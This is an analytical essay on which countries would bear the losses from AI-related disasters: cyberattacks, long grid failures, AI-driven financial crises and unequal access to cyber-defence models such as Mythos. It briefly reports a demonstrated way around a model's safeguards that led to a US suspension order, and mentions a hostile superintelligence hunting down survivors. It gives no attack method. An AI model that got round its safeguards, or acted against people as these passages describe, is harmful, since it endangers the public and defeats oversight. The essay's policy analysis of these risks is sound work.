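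In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their computers. Because this was an accident, it shows which countries suffer when a shared product fails and nobody has chosen a target. Doan and Day (2024) reported that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of those running Windows, but it disrupted airports, hotels and many other businesses.

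China escaped the CrowdStrike outage almost completely. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that hardly anyone there uses CrowdStrike, because few Chinese organisations would buy security software from an American firm that has spoken out about the cyber threat from Beijing. Most of the reported failures in China were at foreign companies.

CrowdStrike's sales give a rough idea of where the harm fell. The company earns more than half its revenue in the United States, according to NBC Chicago, and most of its other customers are in Europe. If losses followed revenue, the American exposure ratio would be above 12. The United States would then bear at least half of the harm while getting 40 percent of the gains in the running example, so it would be slightly more cautious than is best for the world. Revenue is an imperfect guide, though, because one airline's failed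 computers can strand passengers from dozens of countries.

China's escape is only weak evidence that it is well protected in general. The government has pushed organisations to adopt domestic software, but NBC Los Angeles reports that Windows still dominates China's personal computers. If the fault had been in Windows itself, China would have had among the most affected machines of any country. Both the United States and China are therefore likely to be exposed to an attack on the most widely used software, and each is also likely to be exposed separately to an attack on the products it buys from its own companies.

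### Crops without industry

The systems in the examples so far were working again within weeks. Attacks that kept the power off for months or years would cause most of the possible deaths, and the best available evidence on such attacks comes from a study of food.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models how harvests would change if electrical grids failed worldwide. It lists a coordinated cyberattack as one possible cause, alongside nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms and an extreme pandemic. No cyberattack has come close to causing a failure on this scale, which the paper treats as a worst case.

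They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and used present-day data to estimate how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they estimated yields without the inputs that a world without industry could not supply. They assumed that in the first year farmers would still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no electric pumps for irrigation. After that, the stocks would be gone and farmers would have only human labour, draft animals and manure.

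The study covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

| Region | Fall in yields, first year | Fall in yields once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Europe | About 25% | About 44% |
| South America | About 25% | About 44% |
| North America | About 30% | About 48% |
| Oceania | About 30% | About 48% |

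The figures for Africa and Asia are averages over the two periods, whose results differ little there. Yields could fall by 75 percent in parts of Central Europe.

Industrial farming would lose most because it depends on factory-made fertiliser and fuel. A farmer who uses little fertiliser and ploughs with oxen would have almost the same harvest if the factories stopped. On industrial farms, soybean yields would fall by only 15 percent in the first year, because the plants take nitrogen from the air and the tractors would still have fuel, but by 42 percent once the fuel ran out.

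The true losses would probably be larger than estimated. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable worldwide data on seeds, for example, so their estimates leave out shortages of the hybrid seed that farmers buy every year to grow most corn. Africa's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers discarded many African grid cells for lack of data, and their model tends to overestimate yields where yields are already low, so it may miss some of the damage on the poorest farms.

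### Why smaller losses could kill more people

A country whose yields fall less can still suffer more hunger. Suppose one country grows 1,000 kilograms of grain per person each year, much of it for animals and export, and another grows 150. These figures loosely resemble the United States and much of Africa. A 48 percent fall leaves the first country with 520 kilograms per person, and a 26 percent fall leaves the second with 111. Someone living on grain alone needs roughly 200 to 250 kilograms a year. The first country could feed everyone by eating the grain it now feeds to livestock, while the second already relied on imports and other crops before the disaster.

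Food stocks are also uneven. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States has far more stored food per person than most countries, and industries varied enough that it might keep most of them running without trade. The world's reserves would last only 4 to 7 months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. They also warn that governments afraid of being unable to buy imports could ban food exports, which could leave people hungry even while enough food existed.

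A poor country might also wait longer for repairs. Factories can make only a limited number of large transformers at a time, and each takes one to two years. If rich countries bought the whole first round of production, everyone else would wait two to four years for theirs. As with vaccines, the gap between countries would depend as much on who was supplied first as on how fast the factories worked.

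An infrastructure failure would change less for people who already live without essential services, as would a pandemic that stopped those services. Someone on a ventilator in Ohio is in more danger from a blackout than a healthy farmer in Malawi. But a large and growing number of poor people live in cities, where they too depend on the grid and have less money, less stored food and fewer backup generators to get through a blackout.

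Past cyberattacks provide little evidence about which countries would lose most, because the available figures for NotPetya and CrowdStrike count financial losses and affected machines rather than deaths. If an outage of a given length killed Americans at a fifth of the rate elsewhere, Americans would have to go without power five times as long as everyone else for the American exposure ratio to reach 1.

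### Whether the ratio is above or below 1

In dollars, the American exposure ratio is above 1 in all these examples: about 8 in the Lloyd's scenario, at least 3 for NotPetya and perhaps 12 or more for CrowdStrike. An American regulator who considered only domestic losses would still count much of the damage. But some of these ratios may not be high enough to make the gap narrower than in an extinction. China's ratio was about 0.8 in the Lloyd's scenario and near 0 for CrowdStrike, so such attacks would widen its gap unless they hit factories or software that China uses heavily.

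The American ratio, counted in lives, is probably below 1 for a long global outage. This is a judgement about food reserves and speed of repair that no past event has tested. China's ratio is harder to estimate. Moersdorf and colleagues expect severe losses in much of its rice and wheat land, and China has far more people to feed per hectare than the United States.

An attack on the United States alone could raise the American ratio in lives to as much as 25, but only if all the deaths occurred there. The United States is one of the main hubs of the world's food trade, and Moersdorf and colleagues identify American and Central European farmland as the places where a regional failure would be most likely to cause shortages elsewhere. If the loss of American grain killed more than 24 people abroad for every American who died, the ratio would be below 1.

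## Who pays for a financial crisis set off by AI?

A financial crisis can badly hurt countries that had no part in starting it. If Honduran workers in Ohio lose their jobs in an American recession, their families in Honduras lose the money they sent home. The best evidence on how such losses spread comes from the crisis of 2008, which began in the United States. Americans lost roughly the same share of their output as the world did on average, while some poorer countries lost several times that share.

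### Three ways a crisis could start

An attacker could use AI to stop payments or to frighten depositors into emptying their accounts. Many AI systems that trade or lend could make the same mistake at once. Investors could also decide that AI companies are worth far less than they thought.

A collapse in AI share prices would fall outside the definition of a survivable AI catastrophe, because an AI system's behaviour would not have caused it. It could happen even if every model worked safely but earned less than investors expected, so no safety test would prevent it. The losses could still be enormous, and they would spread abroad through many of the same channels as losses from a crisis that an AI system caused.

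The danger from many systems failing together is easiest to see in trading. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of shares, has borrowed $8 billion to buy them, and always keeps its holdings at five times its own money. If prices fall 5 percent, its shares are worth $9.5 billion and its own money shrinks from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. It can now hold only $7.5 billion of shares, so it has to sell $2 billion. One fund could do this without much effect on prices. If similar AI systems ran half the funds in the market, they would all try to sell at once, which would push prices down further and force them to sell again.

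The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world's financial system, takes this possibility seriously. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) urges central banks to find out where financial firms use AI and whether their trading strategies are becoming synchronised.

Sudden crashes in trading may reverse before they do much harm. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent, but they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Mistakes in lending could be much worse, because banks that shared a flawed model could make bad loans for years before borrowers stopped paying. Before 2008, banks and rating agencies in America and Europe similarly relied on models that badly underestimated losses on American mortgages.

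### From a breach to a bank run

A cyberattack can start a financial crisis even if it steals little. In 2024 the IMF estimated that extreme losses from a cyber incident had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion (*Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability*). The largest American bank earns more than that in a month. The main danger of an attack on a bank that size would be the reaction of depositors and lenders.

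The IMF returned to the subject a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Its *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that extreme losses could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. These problems would probably follow one another.

A breach would be most dangerous in software or a cloud service that many banks share. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65 percent less than a year earlier, according to a security company cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). Software makers also have less time to respond. In more than 70 percent of reported cases in 2026, they had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, according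 to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

Customers would then lose confidence in their banks. Those who can't see their balances don't know whether the bank has lost their money or its website is just down, and moving money elsewhere is a sensible precaution in either case. Customers of unharmed banks may do the same if they think their own bank will be attacked next.

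Withdrawals can make a healthy bank insolvent. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans and bonds, and owes its depositors $92 billion. The remaining $8 billion is its capital, which absorbs losses. If depositors want more than $10 billion back, the bank must sell assets quickly at a poor price.

| | Mild run | Severe run |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits withdrawn | $18.4 billion (20%) | $46 billion (50%) |
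| Amount the bank must raise by selling assets | $8.4 billion | $36 billion |
| Discount that buyers demand | 10% | 20% |
| Loss on the sales | $0.9 billion | $9 billion |
| Capital left | $7.1 billion | None, and $1 billion short |

The bank in the last column failed because it had to sell $45 billion of assets for $36 billion, even though it had made no bad loans and the attackers took nothing from it. Those sales would also lower the prices of similar assets at other banks, whose depositors might then start to worry. Many banks have little room for such losses. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's latest stress test, which models a severe downturn, banks with 22 percent of the world's banking assets end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

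A central bank can stop this by lending the bank $36 billion against its loans, so that the bank does not have to sell them. This works only if the central bank can create the currency that depositors want.

ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a report from the European Union's financial risk watchdog, describes how a run might cross borders. In its mildest scenario, criminals attack smaller banks and investment firms. Customers move their deposits to larger banks, and some investors move money out of the EU. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which raises their borrowing costs. In the worst scenario, a hostile government attacks the systems that settle payments and trades, spreads false stories to increase the panic, and leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in.

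The ESRB presents these as illustrations and gives no probabilities. It also acknowledges that most cyberattacks on financial firms have stayed local, partly because few succeeded and they rarely happened at the same time. Cheap AI attacks could succeed more often and coincide more often. The IMF noted in May 2026 that specialised banking software was harder to attack than open-source code, but expected that protection to erode quickly.

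### Are poorer countries more exposed?

The IMF thinks that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed to AI-enabled attacks, because they have fewer resources for defence and attackers may look for the weakest targets. Adrian and colleagues write that banks in these countries run much of the same software as banks in rich ones, but often have fewer people to install security fixes. They also rely more on custom-built programs from small suppliers, which may be slow to repair flaws. However, AI is currently less effective against custom programs because they are unfamiliar.

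These are reasons to expect more successful attacks in poorer countries, but they don't imply that most of the losses would fall there. Suppose a successful attack costs any country 1 percent of its annual income, and an attack has a 30 percent chance of succeeding in a country with an average income of $2,500 and a 10 percent chance in one with $70,000. The expected loss per person is then $7.50 in the poor country and $70 in the rich one. The poor country's expected loss is three times as large relative to its income but about a ninth as large in dollars per person. Similarly, Africa bears only about 1 percent of the worldwide loss in the Lloyd's payments scenario.

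The example leaves out the cost of rescuing banks. A rich government can borrow to support its banks, while a poor one may have to cut spending on schools and clinics or ask the IMF for a loan. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that recent shocks have already used up some of the reserves that emerging economies would need.

### What happened in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States, but the losses in 2008 and 2009 did not fall mainly there. In 2009, output fell by about 15 percent in Lithuania and Ukraine, 8 percent in Russia and 6 percent in Germany, compared with under 3 percent in the United States. Output grew by about 3 percent in Poland, 8 percent in India and 9 percent in China.

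Annual growth makes fast-growing countries look less affected than they were, so it is better to compare each country's growth with its own recent average. American output grew by about 3 percent a year from 2004 to 2007 and fell by about 2.6 percent in 2009, a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the growth rate. Over the same periods, world output, measured at market exchange rates, grew by about 4.2 percent a year and then fell by about 1.4 percent, also a drop of 5.6 points. The United States therefore suffered about as much as the world did, relative to the size of its economy.

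When every country loses the same percentage of its output, as in an extinction counted in dollars, the American exposure ratio is 6.5 at today's incomes. A crisis that spread like the one in 2008 would therefore produce about the same national-global gap for the United States as extinction does, with the American government tolerating about 1.5 times as much risk as the world should.

China's gap would be wider. Its growth fell by only about 3 percentage points, roughly half the world average, after a very large government stimulus. If a future crisis again affected China half as severely as the average economy, China would bear about 8.5 percent of the worldwide loss. With 30 percent of an AI project's gains, it would tolerate about 3.5 times as much risk as the world should, compared with 1.8 times for extinction. These comparisons cover a single year, so they leave out the recoveries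 that followed, which were especially slow in southern Europe.

In *The Cross-Country Incidence of the Global Crisis* (2011), Philip Lane and Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti found that growth fell more during the global financial crisis of 2008–09 in countries that were richer, traded more, had rapid growth in private lending beforehand, or ran large current account deficits. A country with such a deficit spends more abroad than it earns there and has to borrow or sell assets to cover the difference. When foreign lenders pulled back, spending in these countries fell by much more than output.

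Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel had much less success finding patterns. They compared 107 countries, measuring the severity of the crisis by changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings during 2008. They tested more than 60 possible causes, including house prices, bank regulation and foreign debt, and could not link most of them to how badly a country fared. In a companion paper, they found that countries with close trade or financial ties to the United States did no worse than others, and if anything slightly better.

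The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Rose and Spiegel's original work stopped at the end of 2008, before much of the fall in output, and combined several kinds of damage into one measure. Still, the pair found that more than 60 indicators did little to explain the losses even after the crisis had begun, so a regulator could hardly know in advance which countries an AI-driven crisis would hit hardest.

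### How panic helps the country where it began

In most countries, investors who lose confidence in the banks also sell the currency and the government's debt. But in the United States in 2008, the dollar and the price of government bonds both rose, as GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* notes. The bonds are easy to sell in huge quantities, and much of the world's trade and borrowing is in dollars, so demand for both rises when people are frightened or have debts to pay. The American government could therefore borrow cheaply just when it needed money to rescue banks and support the economy.

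The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, could also create as many dollars as its banks needed. Many banks in other countries owed dollars too, but their own central banks could not create them. The Federal Reserve offered to lend dollars to 14 foreign central banks during the crisis. Ten of them borrowed, and together they owed almost $600 billion at the peak. Only four of the 14 were in what were then emerging economies: Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. The rest of the developing world had to use its reserves or borrow from lenders such as the IMF.

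A rising dollar makes all of this harder for countries that have borrowed in dollars. If a company in another country owes $1 million and the local currency loses 20 percent of its value against the dollar, the debt grows by 25 percent in the currency the company earns. The central bank can raise interest rates to defend the currency, but that makes the recession worse.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how fast foreign money can leave emerging markets. In March 2020, foreign investors withdrew about $83 billion, with about $52 billion coming from shares and $31 billion from bonds, according to the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association. It was the largest monthly outflow on record and much larger than any in 2008. Many of these countries still had few known cases, so investors were reacting more to fear and a need for cash than to events there.

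Investors also sold American government bonds that month, including about $300 billion held by foreigners, and for a few days the bond market barely worked. The Federal Reserve responded by buying more than $1 trillion of the bonds in about five weeks. No emerging economy could have done that for bonds it had issued in dollars. But investors began returning to emerging economies within a few months, partly because of actions by the Federal Reserve and by those economies' own central banks, several of which bought their governments' bonds for the first time.

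Emerging markets are still more vulnerable than rich ones. The IMF has found them more sensitive to recent shifts in investors' mood, because they depend more on investors who pull their money out when risks rise.

### Money sent home

Remittances, the money that migrants send to their families, can spread a crisis to people who own no shares and have no bank account. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how AI's effects on jobs could cross borders. Remittances are about a quarter of output in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80 percent of them come from the United States. Remittances from Russia alone equal 37 percent of Tajikistan's output. All four countries have below-average direct exposure to AI, because relatively few of their people do the office work that it can speed up.

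Their findings are about jobs, but a financial crisis would reduce remittances too. Remittances to Mexico fell by about 15 percent in 2009, as the American building industry laid off migrants. A 15 percent fall in remittances from the United States would cost Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador about 3 percent of their output, a larger share than the United States lost in 2009. Remittances to Tajikistan fell by almost a third that year, when Russia was in recession. A similar fall now would cost Tajikistan about 11 percent of its output.

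Migrants do not always send much less money home in a crisis. In April 2020 the World Bank predicted that remittances to low- and middle-income countries would fall by about 20 percent that year. They fell by less than 2 percent, partly because governments in rich countries gave people so much financial support. How much money families in Honduras lose in a crisis therefore depends partly on how much support the US government gives workers in the United States.

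### The same crisis counted in lives

A financial crisis can also kill people, but probably not in the countries that lose the most money. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the 2008 crisis would cause 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009, mostly among girls. They used records of 639,000 births in 30 countries to work out how infant deaths had changed when incomes fell in the past, and applied the result to the growth the region lost.

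In the United States, the recession appears to have saved lives. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared parts of the country where unemployment rose by different amounts and found that a rise as large as the national one lowered the death rate by 2.3 percent for at least ten years. Part of the reason seems to be that the air became cleaner as people drove less and factories slowed down.

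If both estimates are right, the American exposure ratio for the 2008 crisis was below zero in lives, but about the same as in an extinction in dollars. No American regulator would welcome a recession for this reason, because people also care about their jobs and homes. But a regulator who counted every domestic loss, in both money and lives, would still count none of the African deaths. The African estimate is the weaker of the two because it is a projection from earlier downturns, not a count of actual deaths.

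### If AI shares crashed

Americans would bear most of the direct losses from a crash in AI shares. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a fall comparable to the dotcom crash of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion (*Gita Gopinath on the crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*). Finviz's *Gita Gopinath Warns of $15 Trillion Global Loss Amid Record Foreign Exposure* reports that the foreign loss would be twice as large as it was after 2000, relative to the output of the rest of the world.

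Other calculations give smaller losses. *What If?*, from the economics blog Econbrowser, puts American households' shares and investment funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025. It considers a 26 percent fall, like the one after the dotcom boom, which would cost households about $13 trillion. Gopinath's figure implies a fall of about 39 percent. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* estimates that a dotcom-sized crash would cut American households' net worth by 8 percent, or roughly $14 trillion.

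Foreigners own about $18 trillion of American shares. A 39 percent fall would cost them about $7 trillion, so Gopinath's $15 trillion must include losses on other assets. The table compares Gopinath's estimate with what both groups would lose if their shares fell 26 percent.

| | American loss | Foreign loss | American share | American exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinath's estimate | $20 trillion | $15 trillion | 57% | 14 |
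| A 26% fall for everyone | $13 trillion | $5 trillion | 74% | 18 |

Both ratios are far above 6.5. The United States would have 40 percent of the gains from AI and at least 57 percent of these losses, so it would be more cautious about a crash than is best for the world. That caution might not make AI safer, because a rule that delayed the release of a profitable but risky model could itself cause share prices to fall. A government that feared a crash might therefore hesitate to impose such a rule.

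Losses of wealth are also a poor measure of who would suffer. Someone whose shares fall back to their price of two years ago may hardly change how they live, while a factory worker who loses a job because of the crash may own no shares. The Economist expects American consumers to cut their spending by the equivalent of 1.6 percent of output, enough to cause a recession there and hurt exporters in Europe and China. A fall in AI investment would do less damage to the American economy, because much of that money buys chips from Taiwan, which would lose the sales.

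More recent warnings focus on debt. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one important company could not pay, its suppliers would lose expected sales and its lenders might lose money. Vamvakidis and Wu do not estimate how the losses would be split between American households and foreigners. Gopinath's figures remain the most useful guide to that, although share prices have moved since she produced them.

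The dollar also may not protect the United States again. GlobalCapital warns that the dollar and American government bonds might not rise in an AI crash as they did in 2008. In 2025 foreign investors were already buying more protection against a weaker dollar, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025). If American shares fell by 30 percent and the dollar by 10 percent, a foreign investor without such protection would lose 37 percent. The American government might also have to pay more to borrow for a rescue. But a weaker dollar would make dollar debts easier to repay, so some of the poorer countries that suffered when the dollar rose in 2008 could find an AI crash easier to survive.

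## Who gets the defences, and does home protection weaken the case for prevention?

The examples so far take each country's defences as given, but a government can improve its own. Medicine stockpiles, hardened power grids and emergency lending to banks are home protection, because they reduce the harm inside a country without making the disaster less likely. Prevention lowers the risk for everyone, but a country gains less from it the better its home protection works. In 2026 American companies and agencies were the first to use the most capable AI for cyber defence, which may have reduced their exposure relative to other countries'.

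### Smaller losses or fewer disasters

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these two kinds of spending in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They used "self-insurance" for spending that reduces the size of a loss, as sprinklers do in a fire. They used "self-protection" for spending that makes the loss less likely, as safe wiring does. Their "self-protection" therefore corresponds to prevention here, not to home protection.

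A country gets the full benefit of its home protection but only a fraction of the benefit of prevention, whereas a homeowner gets most of the benefit of both sprinklers and safe wiring. Climate policy has the same problem. The Dutch get nearly all of the benefit of building a sea wall, but almost all of the benefit of cutting their emissions goes to people elsewhere. The wall also leaves them with less to lose from rising seas, and so less reason to cut emissions. A country that builds its wall early may bargain harder over emissions, because other countries know it can more easily wait for a deal.

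Ehrlich and Becker showed that ordinary insurance need not discourage prevention, because an insurer can charge careful customers less. But no insurer charges a country more when its AI companies create more danger for other countries.

Protection at home may not weaken voters' support for prevention. Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested whether learning about adaptation to climate change made Americans less willing to support cutting emissions, and found little sign that it did (*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, 2015). A regulator who has to compare costs and benefits has less freedom to ignore protection at home, because a smaller domestic loss reduces the calculated benefit of prevention.

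### What halving the loss does to the sums

In this example, an AI disaster would kill 100 million people, 4 million of them American, so Americans would die at the world's average rate. The disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, and a safety rule would reduce that to 1 percent. The American government could also buy vaccine factories and hospital equipment that would halve American deaths. The table shows how this home protection would change the value of the safety rule, using the same $14.2 million per life and 40 percent share of the gains as before.

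| | Without home protection | With home protection |
|---|---|---|
| American deaths in the disaster | 4 million | 2 million |
| Deaths elsewhere | 96 million | 96 million |
| American lives the rule saves in expectation | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Value of those lives | $568 billion | $284 billion |
| Lives the rule saves worldwide | 1 million | 980,000 |
| American tolerated risk compared with the world's | 10 times | 20 times |

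If the rule costs $400 billion, it is worth it to the United States only if the country has no home protection. Home protection hardly changes the rule's value to the world.

The government might also treat the rule and home protection as alternatives. Either one alone reduces expected American deaths from 80,000 to 40,000, so a regulator who counted only American deaths would choose whichever was cheaper, even by a dollar. But expected deaths abroad are 960,000 with the rule and 1.92 million with home protection, so choosing home protection would mean 960,000 more expected deaths abroad.

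Home protection is still worth having because it saves 2 million Americans if the disaster happens, and a government concerned with the whole world might buy both protection and prevention. The danger is that home protection will replace prevention. It would weaken the case for prevention more than the table shows if people dread very large losses disproportionately.

### Refuges and the end of home protection

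Hospitals, stockpiles and closed borders cannot protect anyone from an event that leaves no survivors anywhere. The American exposure ratio for such an event would be 1 however much the government had spent on these defences. Only prevention would help, and home protection could not make it less valuable.

Refuges are a partial exception. A refuge is a shelter where a small group could survive a disaster that killed everyone else, and perhaps rebuild afterwards. A successful one would turn an extinction into a catastrophe with survivors. But a refuge that held 10,000 Americans would save only 0.003 percent of the US population, so everyone else would have almost as much reason to want prevention as before. A political leader who expected a place inside might have less reason to want it.

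Refuges matter much more if future generations count, because a few thousand survivors might have billions of descendants. Shulman and Thornley mention that a government that gave future people overwhelming weight might build self-sustaining colonies permanently cut off from the rest of the world.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead was sceptical that purpose-built refuges would add much. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he pointed out that submarines, existing bunkers and isolated communities already shelter some people. A new refuge would make a difference only in a disaster that killed everyone in those places but spared the people in the refuge. A hostile superintelligence that searched for survivors would probably find the refuge too.

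An island can be a much larger refuge. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as places where humanity might survive an extreme pandemic, with Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland (*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, 2020). If Australia closed its borders in time, it could save 28 million of its own people and also prevent human extinction, so home protection in one country would benefit future people everywhere.

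### Who could use Mythos

Cyber defence is the best recent example of unequal protection. Anthropic's Mythos model could help attackers as well as defenders, so the company chose who could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off two newer models for all customers |
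| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

The programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. All 11 are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", so it did not intend to protect every country equally.

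Britain was the main early exception to American dominance. Its AI Security Institute had access to the model in April and published its tests that month, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. American government agencies also had access, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* describes weeks of European complaints and several meetings between Anthropic and the European Commission before the company agreed to include ENISA in the June expansion, eight weeks after the launch.

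Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the new organisations or their countries. CPO Magazine lists some that confirmed their membership: NATO, the American login company Okta, and South Korea's Samsung, SK Telecom and internet security agency. None of these is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The unpublished list might include organisations there, but even if the members came from 20 countries, about 170 others would have none. Chatham House warned in June that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

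The American government could also take access away from foreign users. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which was already public, and from Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

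American defenders therefore lost the models along with everyone else. The next such order might affect only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls the order an escalation in export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could keep serving Americans while cutting off everyone else.

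Access has widened since then. Under the October programme, qualified security teams can apply to use Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it similarly said that only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An organisation in Kenya or Peru may no longer need an invitation, but an American company still decides whether it qualifies.

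### A weakness that only some governments understand

In December 2026, other countries had to rely on American institutions even to understand a threat. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and spies on other countries, urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption faster.

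Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had separately found the weaknesses. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). They are keeping their methods secret and have not said which algorithms are affected.

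Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels. At least one more American company knew. Matthew Prince, head of the internet services company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the discovery "a big deal" (YAC News, *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately*, 2026). Cloudflare was one of eight technology companies that publicly supported the NSA's advice, but the group did not say in its statement which of the others knew the details.

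The EU again had to wait. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of reporting by Politico, describes European officials trying to assess the risk and reassure the public with little reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to get the most important facts late. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear they will have to depend on American intelligence agencies to tell them whether their own systems are secure.

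The obvious reason for secrecy is that publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. Anthropic had been more open when the danger was smaller. In July it published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms and said neither affected systems in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

The remedy is also public, since any country can adopt the published standards for post-quantum encryption without knowing what the AI models found. This newer encryption was designed to resist quantum computers, and it uses different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. But replacing encryption across a whole country takes years, and a government that knows which algorithms are weak can replace those first. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If one country finishes the switch two years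 after another, an eavesdropper may eventually be able to read two more years of its messages.

European suspicion of the NSA has some basis in the agency's past conduct. It once built a hacking tool around a flaw in Windows and told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool. In May 2017 attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, which Chatham House says affected more than 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England. In 2026 the agency at least told the public to replace the vulnerable encryption. Nobody has shown that it is exploiting the new weaknesses, but governments that don't have the details of those weaknesses cannot check.

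### A few months' head start

The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in November 2026 that unequal access to advanced models endangers even banks with strong cybersecurity. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB also worries that banks depend on a few outside providers, and that defenders have to follow rules and pay for the best models while attackers use cheap ones.

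The ECB found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of its release. These models often cost much less than American ones, and anyone can download many of them. An organisation that joined Glasswing in April therefore had about four months to look for its simpler flaws before such models could help attackers find them, and one that joined in June had about two. A power company with no early access had no such head start, although it could now use the Chinese models for its own defence. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, so early access may stay useful for longer when flaws are hard to find.

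Even a modest advantage for American defenders could change the comparison with extinction. If better defences halved only the American loss in the Lloyd's payments scenario, the American share would fall from 31 percent to 19 percent, and the exposure ratio from 7.8 to 4.7. The United States would then tolerate about 2.1 times as much risk of such an attack as the world should, up from 1.3 times. For extinction, counted in dollars, the figure is 1.5. Cutting the American loss by about a quarter would be enough to exceed that.

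There is no sign yet that having Mythos has made the American government less cautious. In the programme's first months, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict the two newer models, and President Trump asked AI companies to let federal agencies test their models for 30 days before release. But these measures do not show much concern for people abroad. The June order cited national security, and early testing gives the government another head start in preparing its own defences.

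### Fixes that cross borders

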